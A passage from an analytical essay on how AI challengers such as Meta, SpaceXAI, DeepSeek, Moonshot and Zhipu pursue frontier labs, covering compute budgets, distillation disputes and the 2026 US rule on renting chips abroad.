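Money bought buildings and chips fastest, in months instead of years. The new hardware seems to have helped Meta, which trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, starting from a larger base model than before. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that post-training had targeted and tasks that it hadn't. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than the pattern for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta credits the larger base model, which is plausible, but Meta chose the tasks, and the two models may differ in other ways.

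Research judgement took longer to acquire. Meta had plenty of chips in 2025 and used them on Llama 4. It says its later methods get much more capability out of each unit of compute, which means its earlier methods wasted much of its compute. Hiring eventually fixed this, but it took billions of dollars and most of a year. SpaceXAI has had more trouble keeping people. SemiAnalysis found strong researchers there but also high turnover, which it linked to 12-hour days and seven-day weeks. While developing Grok 4.8, the company also replaced its basic software for reinforcement learning and for running its models, which Musk said "took some extra time", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

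Developers can buy data, at least when another company has collected it. The Cursor deal gave SpaceXAI records of how programmers work with AI, and its next major release scored 16 points higher. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the data, because the base model was also new. Bought data can also need work before it is usable. Musk said the example answers used to train Grok 4.8 had needed a lot of cleaning.

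SpaceXAI has had the most difficulty getting people to use and pay for its models. Few businesses adopted Grok in 2025, partly because it had called itself "MechaHitler". Daily use of the Grok app fell 28 per cent between April and July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). But Grok Bot, an agent launched around August, grew from fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September to more than 600,000 by late October. SpaceXAI cut these users' weekly limits soon afterwards. Musk said that serving them cost too much "relative to revenue", as quoted in Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026).

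Meanwhile SpaceX, which owned the world's largest AI data centre, was leasing computing capacity to Anthropic, a company it was trying to catch. This makes commercial sense if Anthropic's customers pay more for an hour of chip time than Grok's do, but it means that some of Musk's spending on hardware helps the leader.

Meta never had to look for users, since it could put Muse Spark into its own apps. It has also spent money on competing on cost, which doesn't require the best model. Muse Ember, a small model released in November, matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That score is one point higher than Grok 4.7's.

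### Two very unusual owners

Neither case is much of a guide to how an ordinary start-up would fare. Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes and could write off a failed generation of models. Musk could fold xAI into SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June 2026. A company that depended on outside investors would have struggled to pay for a second attempt after a failure like Llama 4. Both developers could also draw on other businesses. Meta had its apps, and Starlink engineers helped to rewrite SpaceXAI's software.

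Looking only at these two also makes success seem more likely than it is. Mistral AI, a French company founded in the same year as xAI, raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025 alone, much of it from the chip-machine maker ASML. It came closest to the frontier in July 2024, when it was 4.6 months behind the ECI trend. By February 2026 it was almost 18 months behind. The September funding round would have paid for a model about a year behind the frontier, but it was only a small part of the estimated $32 billion needed to match the frontier. We can therefore learn little from Mistral's record about what a badly run company with unlimited money would achieve, and Llama 4 is better evidence on that question.

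A large budget isn't strictly necessary to get as close to the frontier as xAI and Meta did, either. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October version of the index, above both Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7, although Moonshot had far fewer chips than either company.

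## Challengers with a tenth of the computing power: DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

Several Chinese start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai outside China), have stayed within months of the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. On average, MiniMax and Zhipu each spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, so the "tenth" in this section's title overstates their resources.

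The gap in research compute is somewhat smaller than the gap in total compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Chinese labs had far fewer customers. A challenger with a tenth of OpenAI's total compute that put 80 per cent of it into research would have about a sixth of OpenAI's research compute, which is still a severe shortage. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, shocked researchers at Moonshot when he joked during a visit that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with.

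### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, in which the model contains many small networks but uses only a few of them to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, this design accounts for nearly all the difference in chip-hours, which is also about 11 times. DeepSeek also did some of the arithmetic at lower precision and compressed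 the data the model stores about the text it is processing, which probably helped it get as much work out of weaker chips.

The press widely reported that V3 had cost $5.6 million. *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI* (Shah, 2025) contrasts that sum with the billions OpenAI spends, but the two figures measure different things. The $5.6 million works out to $2 per chip-hour, so it covers only the rent for the final run and leaves out experiments, earlier models, failed runs and salaries. If the final run took between 10 and 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, the range for OpenAI and MiniMax, then the research compute behind V3 cost $24 million to $56 million. Finishing the run in two months would have taken about 2,000 chips, which would have cost $50 million to $70 million to buy at H100 prices. V3 was cheap for what it could do, but a newcomer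 with $5.6 million couldn't have built it.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the extra training. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek came close to matching o1 about four months after the o1 preview, with about a tenth of the compute.

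### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot took the mixture of experts further. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to Moonshot AI's technical report, 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which is under 4 per cent of the total, compared with 5.5 per cent for V3.

A model's active parameter count gives a rough idea of its training compute, since training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible, pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025.

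At launch, K3 ranked second on the Vals AI index, third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on a leaderboard for building websites. It had slipped to fourth on the Intelligence Index by the time its weights came out in late July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

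In October Moonshot followed it with K3.1 Pro, which is about the same size but used much more compute in post-training. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was then a month old, and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than it could have been, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training. It scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's cybersecurity test, while a version without this precaution scored 90.5 per cent, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Any measured lag in hacking therefore partly reflects Moonshot's decision. Moonshot was also no longer a poor start-up by then, as investors had valued it at about $50 billion and its annualised revenue had passed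 $1 billion in August.

### Inventing better methods

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways a lab could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of their models. Each one closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

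A shortage of computing power may encourage invention. A lab with few chips has to look for ways to use them more efficiently, and it loses less when a risky design fails because its training runs are smaller. DeepSeek invented both the compression method in V3 and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power.

Moonshot's figures suggest that its efficiency improved at about the same rate as the field's. The company estimates that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient overall as K2, released a year earlier, including gains from its new architecture, training methods and data. The older estimate of algorithmic progress across the field is 2.8-fold a year, and most recent estimates are higher. Moonshot's figure may leave out some gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't suggest that the company is unusually good at saving compute.

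Leading labs also have an advantage in finding methods that, like the Transformer, save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested known improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Together, three that work at any size cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves a lot of memory in large models, did not improve the small model's training. A lab that can run only small experiments might test such a method and discard it.

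Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, objects that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few teams now train at the largest scale. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If experiments of that size are enough, the obstacle is serious for a university but much less so for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have thousands of chips.

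The Chinese labs also publish their inventions. Moonshot published the attention method it later used in K3. The method builds on academic work from late 2024, and Alibaba's newest Qwen models use a related design. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, and they publish far less. Epoch AI concludes that labs with more compute may well have the advantage in invention, since Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

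Lambert seems to have changed his mind about how efficient Chinese labs are. In February 2026 he called it misleading to say that they were substantially more efficient than Western ones. After K3 came out, he wrote that they were clearly far more efficient with their capital. One reason he gave, which concerns copying more than invention, was that American labs spend heavily on looking for the next big step, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper.

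### Copying the leaders' methods

A follower that knows what works can skip the experiments that failed. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's research compute and uses 10 per cent of it for the final training run. A follower that copied perfectly and needed no experiments could put all its compute into a final run as large as the leader's.

Real followers fall far short of this. At the shares of computing power that Zhipu and MiniMax put into final training runs, a tenfold gap would shrink only to about eightfold for Zhipu and just over fourfold for MiniMax.

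Still, labs have reproduced some breakthroughs quickly. In 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute.

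Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers catch up much, because leaders copy too. Researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions, and a lab with plenty of spare chips can try a rival's idea at once. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But this view seems too pessimistic in one respect, because followers can adopt a leader's successful method without repeating the many expensive failures that preceded it, and the leader gets nothing comparable back.

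Copying also takes time, however much compute it saves. Even if a follower fully understood a new model on the day it was released, a three-month training run would leave it three months behind. In practice the delay is longer, because the follower first has to work out which of the leader's choices mattered.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger model gives to every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal all these probabilities, so rivals train on the text the larger model writes.

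In one of the clearest public tests, DeepSeek had R1 produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and used them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH are sets of competition maths problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
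| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on the harder AIME. On GPQA it scored little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. According to Epoch AI, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. A developer that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save a huge amount of compute, but these results are weak evidence of how much distillation would save for a model that has to be good at everything.

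For broad abilities, Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation brings a several-fold gain, based on two looser comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so it can explain at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, but people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time. These comparisons are in tokens and parameters, neither of which converts neatly into compute.

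The saving also has limits that more data can't remove. Distilled models tend to do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. The best models also need a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computing on the student's own attempts at each task. A teacher's attempts can't replace them.

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained by distillation can surpass the model it learned from. Epoch AI treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that a version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to Anthropic's own distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had both models and could choose its data freely, which an outside lab cannot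 do.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's February 2026 accusation against MiniMax also named Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three labs collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The labs allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

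DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert estimated that the other two labs collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought the collected data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doubted it would measurably change the lag.

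The numbers grew quickly. In September Anthropic named at least seven Chinese companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
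| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.

These data cost far less than chips. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, they would contain 230 billion to 575 billion tokens. Even at $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Opus 5, they would cost $6 million to $14 million, a small part of what even Zhipu spends on research compute in a year.

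Anthropic concludes that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has detailed records of its own traffic, but it can't see how much the data taken from its models improved the Chinese ones. It also competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips, which its conclusion helps to justify. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar accusations from American officials as having no basis in fact or law.

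### How much of Kimi K3 came from distillation

Lambert argues that distillation contributed little to K3, because it could not have supplied the new architecture, the enormous base model or the reinforcement learning. He explains in *How distillation is used today* that labs mainly use a teacher model's answers early in post-training, to show the new model what good reasoning looks like. The many steps that follow now account for more of the final performance than they used to. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have struggled to get good results from the most capable teachers and have sometimes done better with a weaker one.

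He also points out that Claude Fable 5, released in June, probably came too late for K3 to be trained on its outputs. But this doesn't rule out training on the outputs of older models. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot begin in May, and most of the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded went to Claude Opus models. Moonshot had also been collecting data before February.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks that distillation gives Chinese labs a good starting point for reasoning but is far from the main source of their progress, and that losing it would not hamper them massively. Just Security, however, argues that Chinese efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, citing OpenAI's report to a US congressional committee that DeepSeek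 employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

These positions are closer than they sound. Nobody could build K3 by distillation alone, and a lab that collects tens of millions of answers presumably finds them useful. The two sides disagree about how much distillation helped. Comparing K3 with and without the borrowed data would settle the question, but only Moonshot could do that.

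### What a threefold gain does to the lag

With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 10 months behind. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the effective gap falls from 10 to 3.3, and the lag becomes:

ln 3.3 / ln 14 ≈ 0.46 years, or five to six months

This lag is close to those that evaluators measured on public tests, which were up to five months for K3 and an average of four to six months for the best open models. It is much shorter than the eight to ten months they measured on private tests.

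The agreement is weaker evidence for the threefold gain than it looks, because other combinations of numbers fit just as well. If methods improve 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI's best guess has it, the formula gives a lag of seven months with no distillation at all. The formula can also run backwards, to show how much a challenger must gain from all its shortcuts combined to achieve a given lag:

| Measured lag | Gain needed with a tenth of the leader's compute | Gain needed with a twentieth |
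|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 months | 3.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 8 months | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10 months | 1.1-fold | 2.2-fold |

If the private tests are right, a lab with a tenth of the compute could have reached its position with hardly any special advantage. The public tests imply a larger advantage, and distillation alone would probably not provide it for a lab with as little compute as Zhipu or MiniMax had in 2025. Such a lab would also have had to rely on copying and devote a larger share of its compute to research.

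The calculation also assumes that the challenger's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the lag had stayed fairly steady. It expected the enormous American data centres then under construction to widen the compute gap over the next two or three years. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing.

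### If the leaders block distillation

Anthropic has built programs that search its traffic for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar requests from linked accounts. It also shares information with other labs and checks some users' identities more strictly. In October it stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Stronger defences seem to deter some attempts. Zhipu allegedly tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found it too well protected and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

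The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which draws on Reuters interviews with people familiar with the companies, reports that the defences were slowing Chinese labs by November. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size. Moonshot had also lost time, and had started to distil from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts are evidence against the idea that distillation hardly matters.

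Moonshot's switch also shows the main weakness of the defences, which is that a challenger needs only one good model to learn from. Even the most protective lab can't stop distillation unless all its rivals are about equally careful. Open-weight models make distillation even harder to stop, because anyone who downloads K3 can train on its output without an account, and no company can cut them off. Lambert considers it almost impossible to prevent distillation completely, and thinks restricting chips would have much more effect.

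Governments could add legal penalties. American security agencies named six Chinese AI companies in a September alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. It is hard to define which distillation is illegal, because the technique itself is lawful and common. When American officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

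The harm from a complete block on distillation depends on how much distillation helped K3, which is disputed. Losing a threefold gain would add about five months to the challenger's lag, while losing a 1.3-fold gain would add about one month. In both cases the lag would rise once and then stay there, as long as the challenger's compute kept growing as fast as the leader's.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would fall mostly on independent companies, because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Small Western developers would lose too. Lambert's former team at Ai2, for example, used a lot of synthetic data. The leading labs' terms of service have long forbidden training competing models on their output, but the labs haven't enforced this against small developers.

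Blocking distillation and restricting chips also affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation would soon slow the smaller updates between major releases, which depend on post-training, while a loss of computing power would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A new American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, before Zhipu had finished training GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources expects the rule to delay the release into 2027. The model might otherwise have helped to separate the two effects.

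## United States chip export controls and the 2026 rule on rented chips

The American export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to hold challengers back by limiting their computing power. The controls' effect in slowing Chinese developers has depended on details of the rules. For example, from 2023 until late 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in Malaysia.

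### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS tightened both restrictions in October 2023 and ended legal sales of the H800, the weakened chip DeepSeek used to train V3. In December 2024, the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

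The 2023 rule also barred companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not specify whether the ban covered a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used it over the internet. BIS's general guidance on cloud computing suggested that the ban didn't, because a company that rents out computing capacity ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

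In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a global rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped chip exports to a large middle tier of countries and required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and took 18 months to issue a replacement.

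In December 2025 the US government reopened direct sales to China by deciding to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could sell in China only in limited numbers. The detailed rule followed in January 2026 and capped exports at half of American sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, estimates that cap at about 890,000 chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers and that the buyers would not use the chips for military purposes. IAPS doubts that anyone can enforce limits on use once the chips are in China.

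The Chinese government then kept most of these chips out to protect its own chipmakers. According to the newsletter AI Central, customs agents had orders to block H200 imports, and in April the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the chip in China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that officials told Chinese labs to use domestic chips for inference and considered allowing H200s only for advanced research. By November the United States had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, though approval did not guarantee that the chips would be delivered.

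Chinese companies also wanted to own chips abroad. A disclosure from the House of Representatives on 19 November showed that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had returned every application without a decision, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

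BIS published the rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It sets its limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give a covered customer access to more than 12 million TPP:

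12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This limit is low for training but not negligible. With 760 H100s, a lab would need about five months to repeat the final run of DeepSeek-V3. If pre-training Kimi K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, repeating it would take almost three years. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a lab cannot avoid it by splitting one training run between sites, though it may be able to run separate small experiments at unconnected sites.

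The rule covers customers if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, and so does a middleman who knowingly rents chips on Alibaba's behalf. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review.

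The rule also applies to chips already abroad, so a data centre that starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence even if its chips arrived years ago. Operators that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or drop those customers. Those that do neither risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist, according to Mint. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will decide them case by case, but has not published the factors it will consider.

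Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. The four Asian countries are hubs for renting chips to Chinese labs or moving the chips on to China. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, according to the White House. Ryan Fedasiuk, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, thinks Brazil may be on the list because it has looser rules on disclosing who owns a business.

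The rule exempts computing power that a company uses exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show someone. The exemption could be very large. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that serve Chinese customers, and it gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance. BIS has to decide what counts as a recommender system and how to verify that the computing power is used only for that purpose. Even a company that followed the rule could gain computing power for model training, because moving its recommender system to Malaysia could free Nvidia chips at home for its AI researchers.

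The rule also does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. For years, BIS advised that it did not control the service of providing computing power. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House had passed a revised version by May 2026 despite objections from industry groups and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned renting chips to Chinese companies. A data centre that loses most of its customers has reason to challenge that interpretation in court.

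### Where China's computing power comes from

Estimates of China's total computing power vary widely because much of it is rented abroad or smuggled. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals. The Institute for Progress published its own estimate in October, which the Russian technology site ServerNews summarises in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated only the smuggled part.

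| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | About 2 million (implied) | Not estimated | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | More than a third | Included in total |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million, or 24% | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth | Included in total |

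ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of Chinese compute fell from more than a third to a fifth, but the later estimate used a new model of Chinese compute, so the fall doesn't show that Chinese labs were renting less. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, and their tenants are probably Chinese.

Rented chips make up a fifth of the total, but they are disproportionately important because they tend to be newer and sit in larger clusters than the chips in China. When ChinaTalk counted only the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rose to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs that four Chinese labs had built six leading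 models on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest type, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

Much of the computing power the rule could block had not yet been rented by Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. The rented share would have grown from about 22 per cent to 32 per cent.

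China's own import policy has also limited its computing power. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the 890,000 H200s that the United States was prepared to allow would have added almost a fifth to China's computing power. The Chinese government blocked them, giving up nearly as much computing power as Chinese companies were renting abroad.

### What a month of compute delay means

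ChinaTalk measured the rule's effect as compute delay, which is how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power because of the rule. The calculation counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones, because frontier training needs large clusters.

ChinaTalk found that every 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops puts China's frontier compute slightly more than one month further behind by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how many data centres the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power still reaches Chinese users despite the rule. Uncertainty about this share explains about half of the spread in the model's results. ChinaTalk's headline figure is six months of extra lead, which at that rate implies that the rule stops a little over half of the rented compute. Stopping all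 of it would cause a delay of about 11 months.

A simple formula shows where numbers of this size come from. Let s be the rented share of China's frontier compute, r the fraction of it that the rule stops, and g the factor by which China's compute grows each year. The remaining compute is 1 − sr of what it would have been, and growing back to the old level takes:

delay = −ln(1 − sr) / ln g years

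The Institute for Progress forecast implies that compute grows about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, if Chinese labs rent a third of their frontier compute, stopping all rentals would delay them by 7.5 months, or 0.75 months for every 10 per cent of rentals stopped. If the rented share would otherwise have risen to 45 per cent by the end of 2028, the delay would be 11 months, or 1.1 months for every 10 per cent, which is about what ChinaTalk found. The rule therefore delays Chinese labs more over time if they would otherwise have rented a growing share of their chips.

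A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because Chinese labs keep improving their methods while they wait for chips. If better methods multiply effective compute by a each year, the formula for capability has ln(g × a) in place of ln g. Using 1.1 months per 10 points and growth of 1.9 times a year gives:

| Rented compute stopped | Delay in compute | Delay in capability, methods improving 2.8 times a year | Delay in capability, methods improving 10 times a year |
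|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 months | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 75% | 8.3 months | 3.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 11 months | 4.3 months | 2.4 months |

These are rough averages for the whole country. Another reason ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute is that followers can distil leading models or steal their weights. But running copied models for many users also takes a lot of chips, and the limit is low enough to cover large inference services. A lab with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, so its methods improve more slowly. The table leaves out this effect, as well as any gain for American companies, which may rent the chips that Chinese customers have to give up.

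Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a larger estimate, in which the gap between Chinese and Western models widens from 3–6 months to 9 months. That estimate includes the effect of stronger defences against distillation, so the chip rule can account for only part of the increase.

These controls depend on enforcement. BIS had eight officers worldwide checking on exported chips in 2025, only one of them in South-East Asia. It should have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the budget, according to Mint. The rule was affecting business before any inspections. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Banks were also reconsidering loans to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose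 major Chinese customer is ByteDance. Aolani now wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027.

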